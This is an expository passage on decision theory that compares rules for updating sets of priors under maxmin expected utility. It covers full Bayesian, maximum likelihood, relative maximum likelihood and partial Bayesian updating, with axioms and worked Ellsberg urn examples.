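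Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, studied what relaxing consequentialism allows. Their result, as Hanany and Klibanoff explain it, uses a rule under which later preferences can depend on the earlier choice. If the person initially chose h and then learns E, they prefer f to g exactly when f_E h ≻ g_E h. This rule is dynamically consistent by construction. Epstein and Le Breton then impose all of Savage's axioms except P2 on the ex ante ranking and on every conditional ranking that the rule produces. They conclude that the person must be *probabilistically sophisticated*, which means that they attach one probability to each event and judge an act only by the probability it gives them of each outcome. Such a person need not maximise expected utility, so they can show Allais's pattern, but they cannot show Ellsberg's.

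Under one of Savage's other axioms, the size of the prize should not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. The urn decision maker satisfies this axiom before the draw, because a bet on black with a prize of k is worth k/3 and one on red is worth k/4. Now let the initial choice pay 1 on yellow, and rank the bets given "not yellow" by the rule. With a prize of 1, the decision maker prefers red, by 2/3 to 7/12. With a prize of 3, they prefer black, because the bet on black gives the composite act (3, 0, 1), worth 5/4, and the bet on red gives (0, 3, 1), worth 7/6. The conditional ranking therefore violates the axiom, so Epstein and Le Breton's theorem leaves open the possibility of consistent updating for someone who accepts such violations after learning "not yellow".

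### Possible responses

One response is to give up consequentialism and let outcomes that can no longer occur influence choices. Mark Machina argued that people whose preferences are not separable across events should do this. Hanany and Klibanoff develop the idea for MEU, with rules under which the decision maker bets on black if yellow would have paid 0 and on red if it would have paid 1. They do so mainly because the decision maker cannot carry out both plans under any model that keeps consequentialism.

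One can also require dynamic consistency only for certain events, or allow only certain sets of priors. For a fixed sequence of information, some sets of priors satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. The urn's set C does not satisfy both when the decision maker learns whether the ball is yellow.

Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, drops reduction by ranking consumption plans that specify both the payoff in each state and when uncertainty resolves. A two-stage plan can then differ in value from the one-stage act with the same payoffs, which avoids the conclusion that consistent beliefs must be Bayesian.

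Hill keeps consequentialism and faults the usual formulation of dynamic consistency, which assumes that a person planning ahead expects to learn exactly which of certain events has occurred. Suppose instead that the decision maker thinks they may learn that the ball is not yellow, learn that it is yellow, or learn nothing. They could prefer to bet on black after learning "not yellow" and on red after no news, and a plan that must cover both situations cannot match both preferences. Hill constructs an example like this, with a 2/3 chance of no news, in which the person makes Ellsberg's choices and is consistent across all the situations they have in mind.

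This answer does not help someone who is sure they will learn only whether the ball is yellow. Hill proves that, in that case, consistency requires a set of priors that cannot produce Ellsberg's choices. Hill concludes that a consistent person who makes those choices must expect some other news. That is plausible for an investor waiting for a company to report, but less so for a laboratory subject who has been told exactly what the experimenter will reveal.

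Another option is to leave two acts unranked when the priors disagree about which is better. The ranking that Gilboa and colleagues call objectively rational does this, and common acts do not affect it. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) recounts that, for rankings of this kind, consequentialism and dynamic consistency lead to applying Bayes' rule to every prior. But the priors in C disagree about black and red, so this person leaves the two bets unranked before and after the news.

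Siniscalchi accepts the inconsistency and asks what a person who foresees it would do. The answer builds on the economist Robert Strotz's idea of *consistent planning*, in which people choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the decision maker knows that they will want to bet on black once they hear "not yellow". Before the draw, someone offers to replace the bet with a payment of 1/2 on either black or red. Taking the offer gives (1/2, 1/2, 1), worth 5/8. Committing to red would be worth 2/3, but they know they would not go through with it. If they decline, they will bet on black, which is worth 7/12, so they take the offer.

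The remaining response is to keep consequentialism and require CR or DC only for a particular common act. Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, take a related approach to Choquet expected utility, in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do. They weaken dynamic consistency in two ways and obtain a different updating rule from each.

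Not every common act works for MEU. Fixing the payoff on yellow at 1 throughout gives the conditional ranking above, in which the decision maker prefers red for a prize of 1 and black for a prize of 3. No MEU preference given "not yellow" can produce this reversal, because it would value each bet at the prize times the colour's lowest probability, so changing the prize would not change the ranking. An axiom by the economist Cesaltina Pires avoids the problem by using the conditional certainty equivalent as the common act, so the payoff on yellow rises with the prize.

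## Fixing the act at the conditional certainty equivalent: full Bayesian updating

The simplest way to specify the common act is to use the same one in every comparison. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, call updating rules of this kind *h-Bayesian*. The decision maker picks an act h and ranks f above g given E exactly when f_E h ≻ g_E h. Savage defines preference given an event in the same way, but he needs P2 to ensure that the ranking doesn't depend on h, which is fixed here.

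In the urn example, the later bet is on black if h pays 0 (4/7 against 3/7) and on red if h pays 1 (5/9 against 4/9).

In both cases the two values add up to 1, as they would for someone with a single prior. Suppose that 0 is the worst outcome and yellow pays 0. Extra red balls can then only help, so every act has the same worst prior, a = 1/4, and the decision maker ranks all acts given "not yellow" by expected utility under that prior. If 1 is the best outcome and yellow pays 1, the same happens with a = 5/12. Learning "not yellow" removes all the ambiguity, although it gives no information about how many red balls there are.

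An h between the best and worst outcomes causes a different problem. Let h pay 0, and suppose losses are possible. The decision maker prefers the bet on black, as before. If they are charged 1 for either bet when the ball is not yellow, the bet on black becomes (0, −1, 0), worth −5/12, and the bet on red becomes (−1, 0, 0), worth −1/3, so they prefer red. Subtracting the same amount from both bets has reversed their ranking, which violates certainty independence, so the conditional ranking cannot be an MEU ranking. Raising the prize from 1 to 3 caused a similar violation when h paid 1. In this urn, a single h gives an MEU ranking after the news only if it is the best or the worst outcome available. Gilboa used the worst outcome in earlier work, and he and Schmeidler argued for the best, which leads to maximum likelihood updating.

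### A common act that depends on the bet

To "fix" the common act need not mean using one h for every comparison. An axiom can also describe the common act in terms of f, so that each f has a definite common act but different acts have different ones. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, does this. Her axiom A9, which Cheng calls *contingent reasoning given conditional certainty equivalent* (CR-C), is:

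for every act f and outcome x, if f ∼_E x, then f_E x ∼ x.

This is CR with x as the common act, since x_E x is x. If E occurs, the person holds an act they value at x, and if E does not occur, they receive x. Pires adds that this is not the real reason for the indifference. MEU decision makers do not generally evaluate an act case by case. They are indifferent because they weigh the states in E against one another the same way when they evaluate f_E x before the news as when they evaluate f after it.

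Pires takes the conditional rankings as given, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler construct them from the ex ante ranking. She assumes that the person has a ranking for every event, that news doesn't change how much they value each outcome, and that each conditional ranking ignores payoffs outside the event and satisfies the axioms for MEU. Given E, the person therefore ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities, C_E. These assumptions alone allow C_E to be unrelated to C, the set of priors. But if every prior in C gives E a positive probability, CR-C holds exactly when C_E is the set that results from applying Bayes' rule to every prior in C. This is *full Bayesian updating*, also known as prior-by-prior updating.

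### Why the probability of E drops out

The proof depends on what happens to the probability of E when the payoff outside E is x. To keep the formulas short, let utility equal the payoff, as in the urn. For a prior p, let m(p) be the expected utility of f after updating p on E. Before the news, the expected utility of f_E x under p is

p(E) × m(p) + (1 − p(E)) × x.

Subtracting x leaves

p(E) × (m(p) − x).

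As long as p(E) is positive, it affects the size of this difference but not its sign, so the expected utility of f_E x under p is below x if and only if m(p) is below x.

With any other common payoff t, the expected utility is p(E) × m(p) + (1 − p(E)) × t. A prior can make this low by giving f a low expected utility on E or by putting more weight on the worse of the two parts, and the worst prior depends on both effects. Setting t equal to x removes the second effect.

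It follows that f_E x is worth x if and only if x is the lowest value of m(p) over C. There is exactly one such x for each f, because raising x lowers p(E) × (m(p) − x) under every prior, so the minimum over C crosses zero only once. This x is a *fixed point*, meaning that if the act pays x on the complement of E, the whole act is worth x.

Both directions of the theorem follow.

1. Suppose C_E contains exactly the updated priors. If f ∼_E x, then x is the lowest m(p), so f_E x is worth x. CR-C therefore holds.
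2. Suppose CR-C holds. Take any act f and let x be its conditional certainty equivalent. By CR-C, f_E x is worth x, so x is the lowest m(p). The conditional value of every act is therefore its lowest expected utility over the updated priors.

The updated priors form a closed and convex set, and only one such set can represent a given MEU ranking, so in the second case C_E must be that set. Pires instead proves this part by showing that the axiom would fail for some act if C_E left out an updated prior or included a probability that was not an updated prior. She credits the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray with the fixed-point result, which implies the first direction.

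The theorem requires every prior to give E a positive probability because f_E x is worth x under a prior with p(E) = 0, whatever f pays. Suppose the urn decision maker's set also contained a prior that gave yellow probability 1, along with its averages with the other priors. Bayes' rule does not apply to the prior on yellow, and the averages have the same updates as the priors already in C, so the updated set is the same as before. But (1, 0, x) is now worth x for every x from 0 to 4/9, so CR-C no longer determines the value of the bet on black. Pires shows that C_E must still contain all the updated priors in such cases, but it may also contain other probabilities.

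Pires traces a practical use of the fixed point to statisticians who work with sets of priors. The lowest conditional expectation over a set is awkward to compute directly because Bayes' rule divides by p(E), which varies across priors. Statisticians can instead guess x and compare it with the lowest *unconditional* expectation of f_E x. For the bet on black, a guess of 1/2 gives (1, 0, 1/2), worth 11/24, which is less than 1/2, so the guess is too high. A guess of 2/5 gives (1, 0, 2/5), worth 13/30, which is more than 2/5, so the guess is too low. The answer therefore lies between 2/5 and 1/2, and further guesses narrow that range.

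### The values in the urn

The bet on black with x on yellow is worth 1/3 + x/4, so the fixed point satisfies

1/3 + x/4 = x, which gives x = 4/9.

The bet on red with x on yellow is worth 1/4 + 5x/12, so

1/4 + 5x/12 = x, which gives x = 3/7.

These are the points at which each bet's conditional value, as a function of the payoff t on yellow, equals t itself.

These numbers are also the lowest updated chances over C. The chance of black is lowest with 50 red balls, and the chance of red is lowest with 30. Black had a known chance of 1/3 before the news but has an uncertain one afterwards, because the decision maker does not know how many yellow balls the news has ruled out.

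| Payoff on yellow used to define the conditional value | Black | Red | Choice after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both bets | 4/7 | 3/7 | Black |
| 1 for both bets | 4/9 | 5/9 | Red |
| The bet's own conditional certainty equivalent | 4/9 | 3/7 | Black |

The values in the last row add up to 55/63, which is less than 1, so the decision maker is still averse to ambiguity after the news. Tossing a fair coin to choose between black and red would give them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contained, which is worth 1/2, more than either bet. The bets differ in value by only 1/63, but their ranking does not depend on the stakes. With a prize of k, they are worth 4k/9 and 3k/7, and a charge of 1 for either bet lowers both values by 1. The reversals that a fixed h produced do not occur, because the common act changes with the bet.

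*Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) studies a shortcut for simple bets under Choquet expected utility. The urn's decision maker fits both that model and MEU. The shortcut divides the lowest chance of winning within E by the sum of that chance and the highest chance of losing within E. This gives (1/3)/(1/3 + 5/12) = 4/9 for black and (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/3) = 3/7 for red. Eichberger and colleagues prefer full Bayesian updating partly because, for people who give extra weight to both the best and the worst outcome, it keeps the balance between optimism and pessimism the same after the news, whereas the rules based on a best or a worst common outcome shift all the extra weight to one side.

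### Dynamic consistency at the same act

CR-C goes from the conditional preference to the ex ante one. Cheng points out that the reverse implication, if f_E x ∼ x then f ∼_E x, also characterises full Bayesian updating. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, combine both implications in one axiom, which they describe as dynamic consistency with one of the two acts restricted to a constant.

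Cheng also gives a version of the reverse step for two uncertain acts. He calls it *dynamic consistency given conditional certainty equivalent*, or DC-C:

for all acts f and g, and for the outcome x with x ∼_E f, if f_E x ∼ g_E x, then f ∼_E g.

The version with a constant act is the special case in which f is x. For the other direction, suppose that the version with a constant act holds, and that x ∼_E f and f_E x ∼ g_E x. There is a fixed point for f, an outcome y with f_E y ∼ y, so f ∼_E y by the constant-act version. Given E, f is as good as both x and y, so x and y are equally good, and f_E x ∼ x. Then g_E x ∼ x as well, so g ∼_E x, and f ∼_E g.

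The same holds for strict preferences. By the sign argument above, g_E x is worth less than x exactly when the conditional value of g is below x. If x is the conditional value of f, then f_E x is worth x, so f is strictly preferred to g given E exactly when f_E x is strictly preferred to g_E x ex ante. In the urn, if yellow pays 4/9, the conditional value of black, the bet on black is worth 48/108 and the bet on red 47/108. If yellow pays 3/7, the conditional value of red, the bet on black is worth 37/84 and the bet on red 36/84. The decision maker prefers black in both cases, as they do after learning "not yellow".

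### When yellow pays something else

CR-C and DC-C do not restrict comparisons with any other common act. The urn decision maker plans to bet on black if yellow pays less than 1/2 and on red if it pays more. After hearing "not yellow", they bet on black in either case, so they abandon their plan when yellow pays more than 1/2.

A full Bayesian updater with this C therefore abandons the second of Ellsberg's usual choices, "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", if they learn that the ball is not yellow and can still change their bet. Whether the switch is a mistake depends on whether a payoff that can no longer occur should affect a choice.

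The axiom places no restriction on C either, except that E must have positive probability. Any MEU decision maker can satisfy it by updating every prior. By contrast, Eichberger, Grant and Lefort prove that a Choquet decision maker can satisfy the axiom for all acts only if the weights they put on events are a linear function of a single probability measure, except for events they ignore or are certain of. For Choquet preferences in general, the axiom must therefore apply only to acts with two payoffs.

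### The ranking that all the priors share

CR-C is persuasive up to a point, but its choice of common act can look arbitrary. José Heleno Faro and Jean-Philippe Lefort, in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, reach full Bayesian updating without naming a common act for MEU. They begin with the partial ranking that Gilboa and colleagues call objectively rational, which puts one act above another only when all the priors agree. Common acts do not affect this ranking, so it can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency.

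Dynamic consistency here means that f is unanimously at least as good as g given E exactly when f_E g is unanimously at least as good as g before the news. Under a prior p, the difference in expected utility between f_E g and g is p(E) times the difference between f and g after updating p, so its sign doesn't depend on p(E). After the news, f is therefore at least as good as g when its expected utility is at least as high under every updated prior. No prior is dropped, because any one of them could prevent unanimity before the news and still can afterwards.

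This partial ranking does not determine the decision maker's choice when the priors disagree. Faro and Lefort therefore introduce a complete conditional ranking, ≿_E, and link it to the unanimous ranking with two axioms.

*Intertemporal consistency*: if f_E g is unanimously at least as good as g, then f ≿_E g.

*Intertemporal default to certainty*: if f_E x is not unanimously at least as good as the sure outcome x, then x ≻_E f.

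The person takes the sure outcome if even one prior favours it over f, and chooses f if every prior favours f. To see why this leads to full Bayesian updating, let x be the conditional certainty equivalent of f.

1. If some prior valued f_E x below x, default to certainty would make x strictly better than f given E. But the two are equally good, so every prior must value f_E x at x or more. This means that m(p) is at least x for every p in C.
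2. If every m(p) were strictly above x, there would be an outcome y better than x but still below every m(p). Then f_E y would be unanimously at least as good as y, so f ≿_E y by consistency. Since y ≻_E x, f would be strictly better than x, which is again a contradiction.

So x is the lowest m(p), as in Pires's theorem. Pires assumes the person still follows MEU after the news, while Faro and Lefort assume only that the conditional ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and derive MEU.

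Suppose the urn decision maker learns that the ball is not yellow and must choose between the bet on black and a sure 1/2. The bet's expected payoff is below 1/2 under priors with more than 40 red balls, so the decision maker takes the sure payment. They would give up a sure payment for the bet only if it were 4/9 or less, since 4/9 is the lowest probability of black under any updated prior.

This approach also suggests an interpretation of the reversal at t = 1. Reversals can occur only between acts that the priors rank differently, as they do the bets on black and red, so the decision maker never had an objective reason to prefer either bet. Faro and Lefort argue that someone who follows MEU only because they have to choose need not be dynamically consistent in those choices.

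Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) accept this framework but try to avoid the reversals. Their paper, *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describes the priors as a panel of experts advising a government, for example on climate policy. If the experts all prefer one policy, the government adopts it. Otherwise, it judges each policy by the opinion of the expert most pessimistic about it. The example has the same structure as the urn. The experts agree that there is a 1/3 chance that the climate responds weakly to carbon dioxide, but have no information about how the remaining 2/3 divides between a medium and a strong response. Updating each expert's opinion can then lead the government to regret its earlier decision. Bastianello and colleagues keep full Bayesian updating but enlarge the set of priors, adding experts until the regret disappears.

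### Priors that made the event unlikely

The standard objection to full Bayesian updating is that the decision maker learns nothing about which priors to trust. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2021) illustrates this with an urn of red, blue and yellow balls and a set containing three priors and their averages. The decision maker learns that the drawn ball is not yellow.

| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of "not yellow" | Updated chance of red |
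|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/20 | 9/20 | 2/20 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 8/10 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 | 1/4 |

Under full Bayesian updating, bets on red and on blue are both worth 1/4. The value of red comes from prior 3, which had given the news a low probability. If the person kept only priors 1 and 2 and their averages, red would be worth 1/2 and blue still 1/4. Kovach thinks the person could reasonably conclude from the news that prior 3 is implausible, and so prefer red.

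Pires anticipates this objection and concedes that the rule can look extreme. She replies that someone with MEU preferences is likely to be conservative and would not reject a prior without being sure it was wrong, which an unlikely event does not establish.

The reply works best if C is the set of probabilities that might be correct. It is less convincing in the main urn example, where the decision maker considers only 30 to 50 red balls. They have already set aside many compositions that they cannot rule out, so being unable to rule out a prior cannot be their reason for keeping it.

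Repeated evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, and their set contains a prior for every chance of red from 0.01 to 0.99. Each prior fixes the chance of red, so earlier draws do not change its prediction for the next one. After a hundred red balls in a row, the person still values a bet on red at 0.01, even though the prior that gives this value assigned that run a probability of one in 10^200. Averages of these priors do change their predictions after the draws, but including them cannot raise the minimum. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, also regards updating from complete ignorance as a problem for both full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating.

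However, discarding priors can make people's final beliefs depend on the order in which they learn the same facts, because later news might have supported a prior they already dropped. Kovach calls this a primacy effect. Full Bayesian updating avoids it because it keeps every prior, and Bayes' rule gives the same result for each prior in either order. Among the rules Kovach considers, which keep only priors that made the news sufficiently likely, it is the only one guaranteed to avoid this effect.

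Kovach's axioms show which part of Pires's condition is in dispute. He keeps the requirement that if f_E x ≿ x, then f ≿_E x. A person who would accept f in place of x on E, before knowing whether E will occur, must still accept it after learning that E has occurred. This sets a minimum for the conditional value of f, which a person who discards priors can still meet because dropping priors cannot lower the minimum expected utility. The opposite requirement, that if f ≿_E x then f_E x ≿ x, rules out discarding any prior whose removal would raise the conditional value of some act. Suppose the urn decision maker hears "not yellow" and drops every prior with more than 40 red balls. They now value black at 1/2, but before the draw they valued (1, 0, 1/2) at only 11/24, so they accept the bet after the news on terms they would have refused beforehand. Pires considers this incoherent, but Kovach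 thinks it can be a sensible response to what the news revealed about the priors.

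## Fixing the act at a very good outcome: maximum likelihood updating and the rules in between

Kovach objected to full Bayesian updating because it keeps priors the news has made implausible. *Maximum likelihood updating* is the opposite extreme, in which the decision maker applies Bayes' rule only to the priors that gave E the highest probability. In the urn, only the prior with 50 red balls and 30 yellow remains, because it makes "not yellow" most likely. Black is then worth 4/9 and red 5/9, so the decision maker bets on red.

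A full Bayesian updater abandons the plan made before the draw when yellow pays more than 1/2. A maximum likelihood updater abandons it when yellow pays less than 1/2, including when it pays nothing.

### The best outcome as the common act

Let x* be the best outcome available. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from an axiom that Cheng calls *contingent reasoning given best consequence*, or CR-B:

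for every act f and outcome x, if f ∼_E x, then f_E x* ∼ x_E x*.

This is CR with the best outcome as the common act. In effect, the person assumes they would have received the best outcome if E had not occurred. Pires explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler consider this a natural form of pessimism for someone averse to uncertainty, since the person is disappointed to learn that E has occurred.

This disappointment determines which priors remain after updating. Suppose yellow pays 1, the best outcome, and the decision maker holds the bet on black, (1, 0, 1). Before the draw they worry that the urn has few yellow balls, so they value the bet as if there were 30 yellow balls. After hearing "not yellow", they can no longer win on yellow, but they still use the same prior to value the bet. An urn with 30 yellow balls has 50 red ones, so black now looks less likely than red.

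### Why CR-B needs Choquet preferences

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that CR-B characterises maximum likelihood updating for people whose preferences fit both MEU and Choquet expected utility. A *Choquet* decision maker assigns weights to events, and these need not add up as probabilities do. They value an act by ranking its outcomes from best to worst and giving each outcome the weight of getting it or something better, minus the weight of getting something better.

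The urn decision maker fits this description if the weight of each event is its lowest probability in C. Red has weight 1/4, yellow 1/4 and "red or yellow" 2/3. In the act (0, 1, 1/2), the payoff of 1 on red is multiplied by 1/4 and the payoff of 1/2 on yellow is multiplied by 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, so the act is worth 11/24, the same as under MEU.

For such people, maximum likelihood updating coincides with a rule from the work of the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. In the form that Eichberger and colleagues give, the new weight of red is

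(weight of "red or yellow" − weight of yellow) / (1 − weight of yellow) = (2/3 − 1/4) / (3/4) = 5/9.

CR-B works here because a single prior can give several events their lowest probabilities at once. The prior with 50 red balls gives yellow its lowest probability, 1/4, and also gives "black or yellow" its lowest probability, 7/12. When preferences fit both models, then for any ranking of the states from best to worst, some prior gives every set of top-ranked states its lowest probability. If the best outcome is outside E, the complement of E comes first in that ranking, so some worst prior gives it the lowest possible probability. That prior therefore gives E the highest possible probability, so maximum likelihood updating keeps it.

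### A set of priors for which the best outcome is not good enough

Many sets of priors lack this property. Cheng's example has three states, outcomes between 0 and 1, and a set containing three priors and their averages:

| Prior | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The event E contains states 1 and 2. A maximum likelihood updater keeps only prior C, which gives states 1 and 2 equal probabilities after updating. An act f that yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 is therefore worth 1/2 given E.

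If CR-B held, the act that pays f on E and 1 outside E would be as good as the act that pays 1/2 on E and 1 outside E. But the first act, (1, 0, 1), is worth only 1/2, while the second, (1/2, 1/2, 1), is worth 2/3. The worst prior for the first act is B, which gives states 1 and 3 less total probability than C does. The worst prior for the second is C, which gives state 3 less probability than B does.

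Raising the payoff in state 3 to 2 removes the discrepancy. The act (1, 0, 2) is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 under prior B and 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 under prior C, and (1/2, 1/2, 2) is also worth 1. For any higher payoff t in state 3, prior C is the worst prior for both acts, and both are worth 1/3 + t/3. If f gave 2 instead of 1 in state 1, the payoff in state 3 would have to be at least 4 to remove the discrepancy.

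Suppose we nevertheless used CR-B to define the person's conditional values. For f, the axiom would require (x, x, 1) to be worth 1/2, so x would be 1/4. If the bet paid only 1/2 in state 1, the act would be (1/2, 0, 1), which is also worth 1/2, so x would again be 1/4. The person would value the bet at 1/4 whether its prize was 1/2 or 1, which no MEU decision maker with these payoffs would do. The cause is the same as in the earlier example, where fixing a payoff of 1 on yellow made the ranking depend on the prize.

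### Payoffs that are sufficiently good

Cheng's solution is to let the common payoff depend on the act. A payoff outside E is *sufficiently good* for f if, at that payoff and every higher one, the worst prior for the composite act is among those that give E its highest probability. The payoff must also be at least as good as the conditional value of f, so that the worst prior still gives E its highest probability when f is replaced on E by the sure outcome it is compared with. In the urn example, the lowest sufficiently good payoff on yellow is 4/9 for the bet on black and 1 for the bet on red. Above these thresholds, the conditional values in the earlier schedule stop changing.

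Cheng uses hedging to define the threshold without mentioning priors. An act that pays little on E and a lot outside it, such as (0, 0, 1), has a worst prior that makes E as likely as possible. Mixing it with f_E t provides no hedge if both have the same worst prior. In the three-prior example with t = 1, (1, 0, 1) and (1/4, 1/4, 1) are equally good. Mixed half and half with (0, 0, 1), they become (1/2, 0, 1), worth 1/2, and (1/8, 1/8, 1), worth 5/12. The mixing hedges only the first act, so a payoff of 1 outside E is too low. With t = 2, mixing (1, 0, 2) and (1/2, 1/2, 2) with (0, 0, 1) in the same way gives two acts worth 2/3 each.

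Write x̄ for a payoff that is sufficiently good for f given E. Cheng's axiom, *contingent reasoning given sufficiently good consequence* (CR-S), is:

for every act f and outcome x, if f ∼_E x, then f_E x̄ ∼ x_E x̄.

Cheng proves that an MEU decision maker satisfies CR-S for every event to which all priors give positive probability exactly when they use maximum likelihood updating. To see why, let P be the highest probability of E in the set. All the priors that matter at x̄ give E this probability, so

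- f_E x̄ is worth P × (the lowest expected utility of f over the updated most likely priors) + (1 − P) × x̄, and
- x_E x̄ is worth P × x + (1 − P) × x̄.

These are equal exactly when x is that lowest expected utility. When the common act was the conditional certainty equivalent, p(E) varied across priors but could not affect the sign of the comparison. Here p(E) is the same for all the priors that affect the comparison.

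The reverse step is *dynamic consistency given sufficiently good consequences* (DC-S), which also characterises the rule. It requires that if f_E x̄ ∼ g_E x̄, where x̄ is sufficiently good for both acts, then f ∼_E g. In the urn, if yellow pays 1 or more, red is worth 1/12 more than black before the draw. Dividing by the 3/4 chance of "not yellow" gives 1/9, the difference between 5/9 and 4/9.

Cheng's theorem gave maximum likelihood updating its first axiomatic basis for MEU preferences in general. The simple version assumes that there is no best outcome and that the set of priors has finitely many corners. If there is a best outcome, one can shrink the bet instead of raising the payoff outside E. In the three-prior example, the bet that pays 1/2 passes the test with a payoff of 1 outside E, and its value of 1/4 implies a value of 1/2 for the full bet. If the set has a curved boundary, the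 worst prior may only approach the one that gives E the highest probability as the payoff rises, so Cheng states the axiom as a limit.

### What a maximum likelihood updater throws away

Maximum likelihood updating can discard priors that gave the news a probability close to the highest. Kovach describes an investor who consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay the same or shrink. The experts give "no growth" probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. News of rising unemployment then rules out growth. Under maximum likelihood updating, the investor keeps only the third expert's prior, although the second expert also thought "no growth" very likely.

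The rule also gives too much weight to small samples. Hill considers an investor who knows nothing about a new drug and so initially treats every cure rate from 0 to 1 as possible. If three of the first four patients recover, an investor who updates by maximum likelihood concludes that the cure rate is exactly 3/4, as they would after 75 recoveries in 100. Heyen also argues, using a two-urn example, that the rule has unintuitive consequences.

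The rule is also subject to the primacy effect. In an example of Kovach's, four states have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 − b, 1/4 + 2b and 1/4 − b, where b ranges from 0 to 1/8. Someone who learns at once that the state is 1 or 2 keeps the prior with b = 0 and gives each of the two states probability 1/2. Someone who first learns that the state is not 4 keeps the prior with b = 1/8. If they then learn that it is not 3 either, they give state 1 probability 2/3, although they know the same facts as the first person.

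### Mixing the two rules

Cheng proposes *relative maximum likelihood updating* for people who want to learn something about their priors without going this far. Let C* be the set of priors in C that give E the highest probability, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1. The decision maker forms every average that puts weight w on a prior in C* and 1 − w on a prior in C, then applies Bayes' rule to each. Averaging shrinks C towards C*. The rule is full Bayesian updating when w = 0 and maximum likelihood updating when w = 1.

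In the urn, C* contains only a = 5/12. The upper end of the range for a stays there, and the lower end rises to

(1 − w) × 1/4 + w × 5/12 = (3 + 2w)/12.

The smallest number of red balls that the decision maker still considers is therefore 30 + 20w. Since there are 40 black balls, the bet on red is worth (3 + 2w)/(7 + 2w) after the news. The bet on black is worth 4/9 whatever w is, because the worst prior for that bet is the one that every version of the rule keeps.

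| Weight w | Fewest red balls considered | Black | Red | Choice after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4/9 | 3/7 | Black |
| 1/10 | 32 | 4/9 | 4/9 | Indifferent |
| 1/2 | 40 | 4/9 | 1/2 | Red |
| 1 | 50 | 4/9 | 5/9 | Red |

The full Bayesian preference for black in this urn is fragile, because the choice changes at w = 1/10. A full Bayesian updater who stops considering urns with 30 or 31 red balls becomes indifferent, and anyone who discards more urns bets on red.

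Cheng allows w to depend on the event, so a person may draw stronger conclusions from some news than from other news. Keeping w the same for all events requires a further axiom that links conditional preferences across events.

### Two axioms that name both common acts

The axioms for the general rule use both of the payoffs that have served as common acts so far, x and x̄. *Contingent reasoning with undershooting and overshooting*, or CR-UO, weakens CR-C and CR-S from indifference to inequalities:

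for every act f and outcome x, if f ∼_E x, then x ≿ f_E x and f_E x̄ ≿ x_E x̄.

Suppose w = 1/2, so that the bet on red is worth 1/2 given "not yellow". With 1/2 on yellow, the bet is (0, 1, 1/2), which is worth 11/24, or 1/24 less than the sure 1/2. With 1 on yellow, the bet is worth 2/3. Replacing it with a sure 1/2 on "not yellow" gives (1/2, 1/2, 1), which is worth 5/8, or 1/24 less than the bet.

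Undershooting means that the conditional value of f is at least its lowest expected utility over all the updated priors. Overshooting means that it is at most its lowest expected utility over the updated most likely priors. Together, the two inequalities allow any set of conditional probabilities between those of the two extreme rules. Cheng explains the inequalities by how much ambiguity the news removes. Learning E removes some of the ambiguity about f_E x but can't remove any from the sure outcome x, so f_E x should look worse before the news than after.

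Many sets lie between the extremes, and the other axiom singles out those that come from a weight w. *Dynamic consistency given conditional certainty equivalent and sufficiently good consequences*, or DC-CS, is:

for all acts f and g, and for the outcome x with x ∼_E f, if f_E x ∼ g_E x and f_E x̄ ∼ g_E x̄, then f ∼_E g,

where x̄ is sufficiently good for both f and g. DC-C and DC-S each draw the same conclusion from just one of these indifferences. DC-CS requires both, so it is weaker than either.

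By Cheng's Theorem 3.3, for events with positive probability under every prior, an MEU decision maker satisfies CR-UO and DC-CS exactly when they use relative maximum likelihood updating with some weight for each event. The proof that the axioms imply the rule has four steps.

1. Take an act f whose conditional value is x. By CR-UO neither the undershoot nor the overshoot is negative, so some w satisfies w × overshoot = (1 − w) × undershoot. For the bet on red above, both are 1/24, which gives w = 1/2.
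2. By certainty independence, mixing f with a constant act scales the undershoot and the overshoot by the same factor, so w stays the same.
3. Take any other act g for which the weight is unique. By mixing f and g with constant acts, one can find versions of them that satisfy both premises of DC-CS. They are then equally good given E, which gives them the same undershoot and overshoot, and hence the same w.
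4. With one w for all acts, the equation in step 1 says that x equals w times the lowest expected utility of f_E x over C*, plus 1 − w times its lowest expected utility over C. That sum is the lowest expected utility of f_E x over the averages that make up the shrunken set. The fixed-point argument for full Bayesian updating, applied to this set instead of C, then shows that x is the lowest expected utility of f over its updated priors.

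An observer who knows the person's choices before and after the news can also measure w, by calculating the undershoot as a share of the undershoot and overshoot combined. If all the priors agree on the probability of E, no prior is more likely than another, so the undershoot and overshoot are zero for every act and any w fits.

### Discarding priors by likelihood alone

Kovach's *partial Bayesian updating* uses a threshold instead of a weight. The decision maker keeps a prior if the probability it gave E is at least a fraction r of the highest probability that any prior gave E. They then apply Bayes' rule to the priors they kept. With r = 0 they keep every prior, and with r = 1 they keep only those that gave E the highest probability. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had already used such a rule, with the same r for every event, to model learning and asset prices.

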